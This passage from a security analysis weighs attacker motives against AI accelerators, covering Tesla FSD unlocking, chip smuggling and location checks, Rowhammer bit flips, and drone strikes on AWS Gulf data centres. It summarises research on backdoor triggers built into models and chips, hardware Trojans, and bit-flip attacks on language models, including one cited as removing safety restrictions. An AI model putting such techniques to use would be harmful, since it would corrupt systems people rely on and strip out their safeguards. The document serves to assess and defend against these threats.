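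A state that can't import accelerators doesn't need to profit from each copy. It may accept a slower and more expensive chip to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Even so, it would probably gain more from understanding the original's architecture and adapting the ideas to its own factories than from duplicating every transistor. This may be legal if the state studies chips it bought, but not if it uses an employee's files.

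### Products that are still worth copying

Piracy is most profitable when the pirate can buy the hardware and needs to copy only what runs on it. Industrial cameras, medical scanners and small robots are examples if their models took years of specialised data to train. Products built on FPGAs are especially exposed when the maker leaves the bitstream unencrypted, because the pirate can buy the same chip from a distributor. These products also have long working lives, which gives the pirate more time to recover the cost of a clone.

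Extraction tends to be more practical on weaker processors. Potluri and Koushanfar found that 64% of the attacks and defences they surveyed concerned hardware that does calculations one after another, as many cheap devices do. Most commercial accelerators work in parallel and have received less study. Encryption can make extraction harder, but Zuo and colleagues found in simulations that conventional memory encryption cut a GPU's speed by 45 to 54%. Their own scheme, which leaves the least important weights unencrypted, cut it by only 5 to 7%. A manufacturer competing on price may accept some piracy instead of paying for a faster chip.

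Older chips are more attractive to clone than leading accelerators because more factories can make them. They also attract counterfeiters, because products such as military equipment can stay in service long after a chipmaker has stopped producing the parts, and their owners may have to buy replacements from brokers. A relabelled chip can sell for a high price in that market, even though nobody would put it in a new data centre.

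## Using locked AI services without permission

Someone who wants to use a locked AI service without permission needs the model to run for them but, unlike a pirate, doesn't need a copy of it. Their target is the permission check, which decides who may use the service, on which device and in which country. A driver who switches on a locked feature, for example, learns nothing about the network behind it. Because this attacker needs the accelerator to work properly, they have good reason to avoid any method that might damage it.

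People who use locked AI services without permission mainly do so by unlocking a feature on a device they own, posing as an authorised user, or obtaining computing power that a government or supplier has barred them from having. Depending on the method, a manufacturer may lose a sale, an account holder may get the bill, or a government may lose control over who has the chips.

### Posing as an authorised user

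When a phone checks a face, a neural network turns the camera's picture into a list of numbers, and the phone compares the list with its owner's stored template. Real lists are long, but two numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose the template is (0.2, 0.9) and the new picture gives (0.3, 0.8). The distance between them is

√((0.3 − 0.2)² + (0.8 − 0.9)²) ≈ 0.14

If the phone accepts any distance below 0.3, it unlocks. A stranger whose picture gives (0.7, 0.4) is 0.71 away, so the phone stays locked.

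Stealing the template, as in Tajik and Ganji's example, is not enough, because the phone only accepts a picture from its own camera. A thief would do better to replace the template with one of their own face, or to change the result of the comparison from "no" to "yes". Either would mean altering data inside the phone's best-protected hardware, such as the Secure Enclave, a separate processor where Apple keeps face data.

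An ordinary phone thief has little reason to try such an attack, since watching the owner type the passcode gives much the same access with little effort. An intelligence service might make the effort for one person's phone, but it would usually be unlocking the phone to get the data on it.

Cloud services usually check permission with a password or an access key. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models at their victims' expense, and estimated that this could cost a victim over $46,000 a day. The thieves did not need physical access to an accelerator. TEE.fail showed that forged attestation can also let one machine pass as another, though a host who does this mostly wants the customer's data.

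### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The best-documented case of unlocking involves Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's paid driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers* explains that Tesla builds the same computer into every car, whether or not local authorities have approved FSD. A software lock disables FSD where it isn't approved.

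In spring 2026, devices that defeat this lock spread quickly. Electrek's *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* describes small modules costing about €500 that plug into the car's internal network and activate FSD in countries that haven't approved it. King of Computer Media's *Tesla FSD appears in China to crack the rental industry chain* (2026) traces the spread among Chinese owners to an open-source project that became known in late March, and reports prices of $700 to $2,000.

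Many of the people who wanted FSD had already paid for it. Electrek reports that some Korean owners of cars built in China had spent over $6,000 on a package they couldn't use, and that European owners had waited years for an approval that was repeatedly delayed. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Regulation Is the Issue"...Tesla Denies Responsibility* reports that Korean owners sued to recover what they had paid for the option, which had been unusable in Korea for nine years. Tesla replied that regulation was the only obstacle and that it had never promised a date. In China, a *Beijing News* commentary by 白 (2026), *小螺号｜特斯拉FSD破解引风波*, describes owners who bought the package up to seven years ago and blames their frustration for the growth of the unlocking trade.

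King of Computer Media reports that the unlocking method works only on cars whose owners have bought FSD. If that is right, Tesla loses no sales on those cars, and the owners are using FSD without the regulator's permission. However, Kim Pil-su, a professor of automotive engineering quoted by The Investor, a South Korean business site, suspects that some drivers of Chinese-built Teslas want FSD without paying for it or for a US-built car. He says Teslas built in the United States cost about 20 million won more than those built in China, and FSD costs another 8 to 9 million won. Owners with different devices may well have had different motives.

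Tesla responded in April by switching the feature off remotely. Owners told Electrek's sources that the company had woken their cars, detected the devices and reduced the cars to basic Autopilot. In China it banned some owners permanently, including people who had paid. Tesla also emailed owners to warn that they were "100% liable" for any accident while using a device and that it might refuse warranty repairs. Basenor's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* relays an August post on X that suggests Tesla may since have relented in some cases, but this is thin evidence.

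South Korea's transport ministry warned owners on 31 March that activating FSD without authorisation was clearly illegal, DigitalToday reports. The ministry said a car with the feature unlocked no longer met safety standards and could not legally be driven, and that unlocking it was an illegal change to safety-related software. The penalty is up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won. In late April the ministry asked the police to investigate. By then attempts had fallen sharply, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*.

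The Investor reports that 85 attempts had been officially recorded by 28 April. At that point only 4,292 of the 180,684 Teslas registered in South Korea could legally use FSD, so there was about one recorded attempt for every 2,075 cars that couldn't. The real number may be higher, because privacy law limits the authorities' access to data from individual cars. The South Korean newspaper 서울신문's *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026) reported that in October Seoul police referred 80 people to prosecutors and seized 21 devices. It is unclear how many of those 80 were behind the 85 attempts.

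### Where the figure of 100,000 cars comes from

A far larger figure circulates for China. The earliest traceable version is in Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move*, which states that over 100,000 owners there "reportedly" installed such devices but names no source. The article embeds a technology news site's post about the crackdown, but the visible part of that post contains no number.

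Later reports applied the figure to cars that Tesla blocked worldwide, rather than to Chinese owners who installed a device. ThreatCluster's *Tesla Disables Unauthorized FSD Access in Over 100,000 Vehicles*, a summary credited to the car site Autoevolution, says Tesla disabled FSD in over 100,000 cars worldwide. By November, *特斯拉全球封十万破解车，国内车主会被波及吗？* (马力工坊, 2026), a Chinese article labelled as AI-written, had repeated the worldwide total but said the ban could affect only a few cars in China.

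The timing also casts doubt on the figure of 100,000 installations. If the method became public in late March and Tesla's crackdown was under way by mid-April, that many installations would have meant thousands a day, at a total cost of around €50 million. Without a count from Tesla, a regulator or a seller, the figure is as unreliable as a rumour.

There is much better evidence of a market in China. *特斯拉FSD低价破解生意盯上中国车主* (2026), a report relayed by the finance site 金融界, found video platforms, second-hand marketplaces and garages offering to unlock FSD for between several thousand and 30,000 yuan, when the official price was 64,000 yuan. King of Computer Media describes owners renting out unlocked cars for 100 yuan an hour. The cars carried notices telling drivers never to update the software, use Tesla's fast chargers or join another device's Wi-Fi, in case Tesla noticed. Some of this demand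 may now fade, because Tesla started sending an official version to eligible cars in China in December, according to TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026).

### Whether anyone attacked the accelerator

The unlocking device sends messages over the network that links the car's electronic units, and the car responds as though the feature were permitted. The device doesn't touch the accelerator, which then runs Tesla's own neural networks as Tesla designed it to.

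This attack is physical in the sense that the owner needs access to the car and adds hardware to it. But it works by forging messages, which is ordinary hacking, and it doesn't exploit the physical behaviour of any chip. Rowhammer is the reverse case, because it exploits a chip's physical behaviour without needing physical access. The most accurate description is probably a physical attack on the car, aimed at a permission check outside the accelerator. It still belongs in a study of motives, because the owner wants the work the accelerator does.

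Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin unlocked a paid feature in a Tesla by attacking the AMD processor in its infotainment computer, which runs the screen and navigation. Disturbing the processor's voltage let them switch on heated rear seats, which Tesla sold as an extra. They also extracted the key that identifies the car to Tesla's servers, so somebody could use the method to make one car's computer pass as another's. They presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August 2023, and later used voltage disturbance to extract data from Tesla's Autopilot computer.

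That was a fully physical attack, but it targeted a general-purpose processor, and the attackers gained the use of a heated seat. Neither case involved physically attacking an AI accelerator in order to use it.

The two cases also differ in how well the maker could respond. Tesla could detect the plug-in devices remotely and shut the feature off. An update can't remove the weakness in the AMD processor, but Tesla had already made it less useful. The researchers later said Tesla had told them that its newer software accepts changes to paid features only if Tesla has signed them, and that a separate computer in the car checks the signature. Unlocking the seats would therefore take a second break-in. The location of the permission check can matter more than how well any one chip resists tampering.

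### What a Korean owner stands to gain and lose

The plausibility formula from earlier, U = pG − C − qL, suits this case unusually well, because most of the terms have published prices. Suppose a Korean owner values FSD at $6,000, about what some owners paid for it. The device costs about $550 and the maximum fine is about $13,200, by Electrek's conversion. If the device is certain to work, the owner breaks even when

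$6,000 − $550 − q × $13,200 = 0

which gives q = 5,450 / 13,200, or about 41%. An owner who cared only about money would install the device if the chance of being fined were lower than that. The result depends on the exchange rate. Kenney (2026), in *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode*, puts the same fine at around $15,000, which lowers the break-even chance to 36%.

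Nobody knows the actual chance. If the 85 recorded attempts were nearly all there were, 80 referrals to prosecutors would mean that the authorities caught almost everyone. If they missed thousands of others, an owner faced little risk. The 80 referrals would amount to a 41% risk only if about 195 people had used a device and all 80 of those referred got the maximum fine.

The calculation also leaves out several large costs:

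- **Prison.** A court can impose up to two years instead of a fine. Most owners would probably pay far more than $13,200 to avoid that, so even a small chance of prison could outweigh the gain.
- **Loss of the feature.** If there is an even chance that Tesla shuts the device out before it has been of any use, p falls to 0.5 and the break-even chance of a fine drops to about 19%. If p is below about 9%, the device is a waste of money even without a fine. An owner who has paid for FSD may also lose the right to use it once regulators approve it.
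- **Crash liability.** This could be the largest item. If unlocking adds a 1% chance of a $500,000 bill that insurance won't cover, the expected cost is $5,000, nearly the whole of the gain. That risk is invented, and according to Schock (2026), in *Schwarzfahrer*, Korean police knew of no accidents caused by the unlocking.

The drop in attempts in April is consistent with this. The law already set the penalty, but Tesla's shutdowns made owners much more likely to lose the feature. However, the ministry had also just publicised the penalty, so it's impossible to tell whether the shutdowns or the publicity discouraged owners more.

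A rational owner also compares the device with legal ways of getting FSD. On Kim's figures, buying a US-built car with FSD instead of a Chinese-built one without it cost an extra 28 to 29 million won, or about $19,000 to $20,000. The device cost roughly 3% of that extra amount. The legal route has since become cheaper. Bizhankook's *Tesla FSD V14 Lite Launched in Korea* reports that Tesla extended a version of FSD to Model 3 and Model Y cars built in the United States. Completed sales of eligible used Teslas on one Korean marketplace then rose to 3.2 times their earlier level, according to Money Today's *With FSD unlocked, used Teslas become 'precious'* (2026), although prices of older US-built Model Ys rose only 2%. Many people will evidently pay for a car authorised to use FSD when the extra cost is modest.

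### Obtaining barred computing power

The stakes are much higher when the service is computing power itself. The United States restricts exports of the most capable AI chips to China, and a smuggling trade has developed in response. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade.

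Prosecutions provide firmer figures. In the Operation Gatekeeper case, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. The US Department of Justice said that they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In the Florida case, the defendants allegedly shipped 400 A100 chips to China. They also planned to send ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s, but investigators stopped those shipments.

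In the largest case, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, in March 2026. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers as a front for Chinese customers, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The defendants allegedly set out dummy servers for inspectors to count.

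A barred customer can sometimes use the chips without moving them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented Nvidia servers. Whether such rental is allowed depends on the customer and the rules in force, and the rental is much harder to spot than a missing server.

Stealing an AI chip from a warehouse is a physical attack because the thief seizes somebody's hardware, but smuggling one generally isn't, because the manufacturer has been paid and the buyer wants the chip intact. Smugglers also aim for unauthorised use, but they achieve it by using false paperwork to get around export licensing, which nothing on the chip enforces. The licensing rules can also change. On the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s,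 one of the chips in the case, to approved customers in China.

### Location checks as a new lock

Some proposals would put the lock on the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled AI chips to have a way to verify their location. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

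One design measures how long a chip takes to reply. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge to sign and return, as in attestation. No signal can outrun light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. If t is the time for the round trip and v the speed of the signal, the chip's distance d is at most

d = v × t / 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than about 400 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a congested network can also delay replies from a nearby chip.

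The owner of a smuggled chip now has no reason to tamper with it, since it works as well as a legal one. A location check would give the owner a reason, especially if chips that failed it stopped working. Suppose a company holds 1,000 smuggled chips worth $30,000 each. Defeating the check would be worth up to $30 million, compared with $6,000 for a Korean driver, so the company could spend millions on a laboratory. The company might also be beyond the reach of American courts. Forged attestation is relevant here because a check that relies on a chip's signature is only as secure as the signing key.

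A check that only reported the chip's location would create a weaker motive to attack the chip, since it would keep running and the report would mainly endanger the chip's supplier. But even law-abiding owners might resent a lock that can disable their hardware. In 2025, Nvidia publicly opposed building "kill switches" into its chips, arguing that hackers and hostile states could exploit them.

The first smugglers to encounter location checks would probably look for chips without them, because earlier models will be on the second-hand market for years. Tampering with newer chips becomes the better choice only once the older ones are too slow for the work or too scarce.

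## Corrupting what an accelerator computes

A saboteur can make an accelerator produce wrong answers while the device keeps running as usual. This differs from unauthorised use, such as a driver unlocking a paid feature, which requires the accelerator to work properly. Stopping or destroying the machine is a separate goal, because the victim then knows at once that something is wrong.

The wrong answers can take several forms. General degradation makes a model worse at everything, which would suit a competitor who wants a rival's product to disappoint customers, or a state that wants an enemy's systems to be unreliable. A chosen error changes the answer only for particular inputs. A burglar, for example, might want a door camera to accept one extra face. A backdoor, or hidden trigger, makes the model err whenever the input contains a pattern the attacker picked, such as a small coloured square.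 This suits an attacker who doesn't yet know when or where they will need the error.

These attacks target the integrity of the model's weights and of the chip's arithmetic. The chip computes with the copy of the weights in its memory and with its own adders and multipliers, so an attacker who changes any of these can change the answers. This can happen even if the manufacturer has tested the model thoroughly, signed the file and set the device to check the signature each time it starts, because the signed file itself is unchanged.

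### What one flipped bit does

A common 16-bit format stores a positive number as

value = (1 + m/1024) × 2^(e − 15)

where m is a ten-bit number and e a five-bit number. (The remaining bit is the sign.) The neuron used as an example earlier has a weight of 0.5, which the format stores as m = 0 and e = 14. Flipping the lowest bit of m gives (1 + 1/1024) × 0.5, or about 0.5005, and the neuron's output rises from 0.5 to 0.5005. Flipping the highest bit of e adds 16 to it, which is why the weight jumps to 2^15, or 32,768, as mentioned earlier. The next layer would hardly notice the first error, but the second would swamp everything else it receives.

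Integer formats limit the damage a flipped bit can do. Suppose the chip stores the same weight, 0.5, as the 8-bit integer 50 and multiplies it by 0.01. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight to 0.51. The highest bit counts for −128, so flipping it changes the weight to −0.78. That is still a serious error, but no single flip can change this weight by more than 1.28.

The GPUHammer experiment showed the same contrast on real hardware. Lin and colleagues tested four of their bit flips on five image-recognition networks. Two of the flips could hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and they cut one network's accuracy from 80.26% to under 0.1%, about what random guessing would achieve with a thousand categories. The other two hit low-order bits and left its accuracy at 80.24% or better. The team moved the victim's data in memory so that each flip landed on a different weight, and needed about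 eight attempts to ruin a network.

### Why engineers expected networks to cope

Tajik and Ganji warn that a neural network's ability to tolerate faults, which they call graceful degradation, depends on its size, design and training, and that small networks may not have it. Engineers had long assumed that neural networks tolerate faults, because they spread their work over many neurons. Most of the early research concerned accidental faults, such as those caused by ageing or heat, which are not aimed at the most damaging bit.

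Security researchers then began choosing which faults to cause. In 2017 Liu and colleagues showed in simulation that changing a few parameters, such as biases, could make a network misclassify. Another group used a laser to test how well this worked on a real chip. By 2019, researchers could change a network's answer for one image while preserving its answers for others, and could search its weights for the most vulnerable bits. *Terminal Brain Damage*, a simulation study from that year, found that almost half of the weights it examined had a bit that could seriously reduce accuracy if flipped.

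The old assumption was partly right, because networks tolerate most faults quite well. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) randomly flipped about three in every 10,000 weight bits in OPT-125M, a small language model, or more than 100,000 bits per trial. Most of the 500 trials left the model close to normal, but 26 made it collapse. Some of those collapses could be reproduced with a single flip, so tolerance of most faults offers little protection against an attacker who can choose the fault.

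Language models have the same weakness despite their size. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping one chosen bit can reduce a large language model almost to random guessing. The altered weight stays within the normal range for its layer, so a check for abnormally large weights would miss it. *SilentStriker* (2025) reports an attack that flipped 50 bits in QwQ-32B, about one in every five billion. Accuracy on several tests fell below 10%, but the text still read naturally, which would suit a saboteur better. *TFL* (2026) describes a shift in this research from ruining models towards causing specific errors, and cites PrisonBreak, an attack that removes a model's safety restrictions with fewer than 25 flips.

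### Finding memory that will flip the right bit

An attacker who knows which bit to flip also needs a memory cell that will flip there. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that any bit can be flipped. It cites a figure of 0.05% for the share of cells that are vulnerable, and their locations vary from chip to chip. If those cells were scattered at random, an attacker who needed one particular bit in a 4-kilobyte page of memory would have to try about 2,000 pages. An attacker who needed two particular bits in the same page would have to try 4 million pages, or 16 gigabytes. An average page would also have about 16 vulnerable cells, so hammering it could cause other flips that spoil the intended effect.

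Roy and colleagues first mapped the weak memory cells, then designed a hidden trigger around them. On three ordinary memory chips, the trigger worked on close to 90% of the images that contained it, and accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%. The attacker must know the model, run code on the same machine and have time to map its memory.

Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, extended the method to an Intel processor whose built-in GPU shares the main memory. Across three image networks in two number formats, the trigger worked 88.9% of the time on average, and normal accuracy averaged 86.3%. They assume the attacker can pause the victim's program at two precise moments. On an ordinary Linux system, that usually requires access to the victim's user account or administrator rights, and someone with either could probably tamper with the model more directly.

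Large accelerators with HBM may be harder targets, since neither of the Toronto team's GPU attacks produced flips in the HBM cards it tested. But an attacker can sometimes go around the accelerator's memory. *JITterFlip* (2026) used Rowhammer on the main processor's memory, where it flipped one bit in the code that directs the GPU's work. This made all four language models tested worse at predicting text. (A different flip left the answers intact but made them about 100 times slower.)

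### Error correction makes quiet sabotage noisy

GPUThor showed that error correction doesn't stop Rowhammer on an A6000. With correction on, Lin and colleagues recorded 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one that it silently "corrected" to the wrong value. A saboteur who hammered blindly would therefore crash the card many times for each hidden change, and that change would do damage only if it hit a weight that mattered.

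A patient attacker can locate suitable bits one at a time without causing the crashes. This took the team about four days, after which it needed less than two minutes to gain access to memory that should have been off limits. An attacker with that access can rewrite the weights regardless of where the weak cells are. For shared GPUs, this may be the more serious threat to a model's integrity.

A silent error can leave some trace, because the card treats it as an error it has repaired, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says it leaves none. A sudden rise in repaired errors can reveal an attack, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, passed on NVIDIA's advice to watch for such errors and for unexpected resets, and to isolate the host's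 memory from the GPU. Cloud providers can also keep different customers' data in separate memory banks, because GPUHammer required them to share one. These precautions reduce speed somewhat and cost some money, but much less than replacing the cards.

### Trojans from a malicious supplier

A supplier can build a fault into the circuit, so it doesn't need to find weak memory cells. Three recent designs show how much control building in a fault requires.

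*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker adjusts one to three neurons to produce unusually high values when a small square appears in the image. One tiny circuit on the chip detects those values, and another raises the score of the attacker's chosen category. On any other chip, the altered model still labels the image correctly, so tools that scan models for backdoors find nothing.

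In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) altered the compiler that turns a model into an FPGA circuit, without changing the model itself. Their Trojan counts the inputs processed and starts to interfere when the count reaches a chosen number, which was five in the experiments. In the harshest setting, the circuit then classifies every input as category 3. The compiler's own check missed the Trojan because it tests one input at a time and resets the counter before each test.

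*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that swaps the wires feeding an adder, without adding any circuitry. Because A + B equals B + A, the swap doesn't change the sum, but it changes which transistors are under electrical stress most often. Those transistors wear out and slow down sooner. After some years, the adder can no longer finish before the chip reads its result, so the chip reads a wrong number.

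| Design | What the supplier must control | Overhead | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMLOCK | The chip's design or manufacture, and the software that loads the model | At most 0.1% more area and 3.4% more power | 93–100% of images with the square get the chosen label, and normal accuracy falls by less than 3 points | Circuit estimates from design software |
| FINN-Tro | The compiler, but not the model or its training data | Up to 7.5% more of some FPGA resources, or 4% for the larger network | In the worst case, accuracy falls from 84.19% to 10.00% on the larger network | A real FPGA board |
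| Rewired adders | The factory, or a supplier of circuit blocks | Virtually none | After four years, an average accuracy loss of 51% for image networks and 14% for transformers, the type behind language models | Simulation |

HAMLOCK is the most precise of these attacks, but it has an advantage over simpler sabotage only if somebody will scan the altered model. The supplier must already be able to change the model's weights, and could plant an ordinary backdoor there without altering the chip. In one of the two scenarios that Amgain and colleagues consider, the victim trains the model, hands it to the manufacturer and never inspects the weights again, so an ordinary backdoor would probably be enough. The claim that the circuit is undetectable also needs some caution, because it rests on the circuit's small size and the team ran no hardware-detection tests. The design is meant for custom chips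 and FPGAs in edge devices, not for GPUs.

FINN-Tro is cruder, and the owner would probably notice its worst setting quickly. That setting reduces accuracy to 10%, which is what a device scores if it gives the same answer every time and there are ten equally common categories. Running a few dozen consecutive inputs on the finished board would expose a counter set to five. A sensible attacker would choose a much larger number and a milder error, and Ahmed and colleagues point out that both are easy to set. The mildest version they tested lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

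The rewired adders are the hardest to spot in a new chip, because every sum is correct. They are also the hardest to use, because the attacker can't choose when an error happens or what it is. Accuracy barely changes in the early years because manufacturers leave a safety margin in the timing. Many data-centre chips may be retired before the damage matters, though chips in cars and weapons stay in service longer. An operator who suspected the problem could run the chip at a lower clock speed to give the slow adders more time to finish. Heidary and Joardar suggest that the aim might be to damage the manufacturer's reputation. That fits the method better than an attack on any particular user.

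### Would anybody know?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of someone physically corrupting an AI accelerator's answers. Amgain and colleagues concede that such incidents have not been widely observed on deep-learning accelerators, but argue that known weaknesses in models and hardware show that skilled attackers could do it. They cite hidden functions that researchers found in a military-grade FPGA and in secure startup hardware. Those examples show that unwanted circuitry can reach important products, but not that anyone has used it to corrupt a neural network.

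Victims may mistake attacks for ordinary faults, which could explain the lack of cases. Amgain and colleagues argue that a failure caused by HAMLOCK would be nearly impossible to trace because it would look like a random hardware glitch. GPUThor lends this some support, as it caused so many errors on one A6000 that within 18 hours the card marked itself as eligible for replacement under warranty. An owner who knew nothing about the attack might well just send it back. Bit flips in memory also disappear when the machine restarts, while the file on disk stays intact.

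But the attacks that would be most useful are harder to pass off as random glitches, which don't favour one category or occur whenever a certain square is in view. If a car or scanner keeps a recording of its input, an investigator can run the same input through the same model on another make of chip. With HAMLOCK, the second chip would give the right answer. Another unit of the same product might not help, since every unit could contain the same Trojan. For bit flips, the investigator can compare the weights in memory with the original file, as long as nobody has restarted the machine. For small devices, *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, by Rahaman, Paria and colleagues, also highlights the use of performance counters to spot a network that is running abnormally.

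The glitch argument also only partly explains the lack of reported attacks. Suppose that victims recognise and report one attack in ten. If there had been 20 attacks, the chance that none had been reported would be 12% (0.9^20). With 50, it would be about 0.5%. This rate is invented, but unless the true rate is extremely low, the public record is compatible with a handful of hidden attacks but not with a widespread practice. Secret services may also find attacks and not disclose them, which would lower the rate for military systems in particular.

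### Easier ways to cause the same mistake

The people with the best physical access to an accelerator often have the least reason to corrupt its output. A car's owner can disturb its voltage or point a laser at its chips, but would be sabotaging their own car. An attacker who wants to harm somebody else has to reach the device secretly, corrupt it through the supply chain or act from a distance. Owners do sometimes want a wrong answer. For example, a lorry driver might want a fatigue camera to report that he is awake, but he would try sunglasses or a sticker over the lens before attacking the accelerator.

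The main alternative to a fault attack is usually to alter what the sensor sees. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or shine a light into the camera, without knowing the model or opening the car. This affects only the cars that pass that spot, and witnesses may notice. A Trojan could affect every car with the chip, at a time the attacker chooses. Ahmed and colleagues describe a Trojan called ShrinkBox, which tampers with the boxes that a driving system draws around objects, so that the system misjudges distances and warns the driver late or not at all. A terrorist group might want to cause such failures but is unlikely to control a chip supplier. A supplier could cause them but would risk its whole business. The plausible attackers are therefore mainly states, and a state with such access might save it for a war.

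Attackers have even less reason to target the chip in a medical device. Someone who wants one patient misdiagnosed can change the stored image or the written report, both of which are probably easier to reach than the scanner's accelerator. Corrupting the scanner would harm patients at random, so it makes little sense for an attacker with a single target. A competitor might hope to damage the maker's reputation, but the people responsible would risk prison for a benefit the company may have to share with every other rival.

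Cloud tenants can run a Rowhammer attack cheaply, but few would gain much from it. A tenant doesn't normally know whose model is on the same card, and the owner will soon reload a model that starts producing nonsense. Someone who wants a language model without safety restrictions can download an open-weight model and retrain it, which is much simpler than flipping bits in someone else's copy. The most likely attacker is one who wants control of the whole machine and corrupts a model only incidentally.

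Weapons provide the best motive. Armies already fool sensors with camouflage, decoys and smoke, but the enemy knows about these and trains its systems to cope. With a hidden trigger in the chips of the enemy's drones, an army could paint a pattern on its vehicles that made the drones consistently classify them as something harmless. The trigger would work on every drone with the altered chip and could stay unused until needed. This could be worth a great deal to a state that makes chips or tools its rivals depend on, and the courts would be little deterrent. But the state would have to get the chip into the right weapon and keep the trigger working through years of model updates, which is difficult. With HAMLOCK, someone would have to adjust the neurons again after each update, so the state would need lasting influence over the software as well as the hardware. A fault that depends only on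 the chip, such as the rewired adders, would survive the updates but give the state much less control over when the weapon fails.

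## Disabling or destroying accelerators

An attacker who only wants to stop an AI system avoids most of the difficulties of other attacks. They don't need the model's weights, a key or a second board to practise on, and they may not even know which chips are in the building. The asset they attack is availability, which means that the accelerators, and the power and cooling they depend on, work when their owner needs them.

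A site can run only as many accelerators as it can both power and cool:

usable accelerators = min(working chips, chips with power, chips with cooling)

If an attack leaves a site of 10,000 accelerators with enough power for 8,000 but enough cooling for only 3,000, the site can run only 3,000, even if every chip is undamaged. Power and cooling equipment often stands outside the building, where it is easier to hit than the racks. Damage to this equipment is also easier to undo than damage to the chips, because the owner has to replace burnt chips.

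Backups protect a model much better than they protect the service that runs on it. If a developer keeps a copy of the weights in another country, the model survives the bombing of a data centre, but the developer still needs a similar number of accelerators to serve the same customers.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March a fire cut the power at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). EnterpriseAM reports that for the first day AWS said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire. AWS then acknowledged that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the UAE and that another drone had landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. Fortune's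 *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes AWS describing structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are clusters of one or more data centres, so that a failure in one zone doesn't bring down the others. This works well against accidents. If each of two zones is down 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both are down together only 0.01% of the time. But an enemy who can reach one zone can probably reach the other on the same night, so failures caused by attacks are likely to be related. The drone strikes seriously impaired two of the three zones in the UAE, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*.

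The outages hit banks, payment firms and delivery apps. Several companies, including the ride-hailing firm Careem and the food-delivery firm Talabat, recovered within days by moving to Amazon sites in other parts of the world. Drones struck Bahrain again in April, and the AWS region there was still effectively offline more than six months after the first strike. On 15 September, AWS told customers that it could not restore anything they had kept only in one of the UAE zones, according to the notice quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the same was true of anything kept only in Bahrain. AWS promised to replace the equipment but gave no date.

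AWS conceded that the damage from Iranian drone strikes on its data centres "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). Most customers had a backup elsewhere or could still copy their data out. The permanent losses were among customers who had relied on a single zone in the UAE or on the Bahrain region alone.

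### What happened to Stargate UAE

The strikes also threatened a much larger project that was not yet running, the UAE–US AI Campus. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project with American partners, and the plan is for five gigawatts of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The first phase, a one-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE, is expected to cost $30 billion. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed the construction site on a map. The site is close to an air base that hosts American troops.

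Six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the plan, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The project would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site of ten square miles. Officials were considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details. The first phase was expected to go ahead with some extra protection. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that builders have finished the two buildings that will supply the first 200 megawatts.

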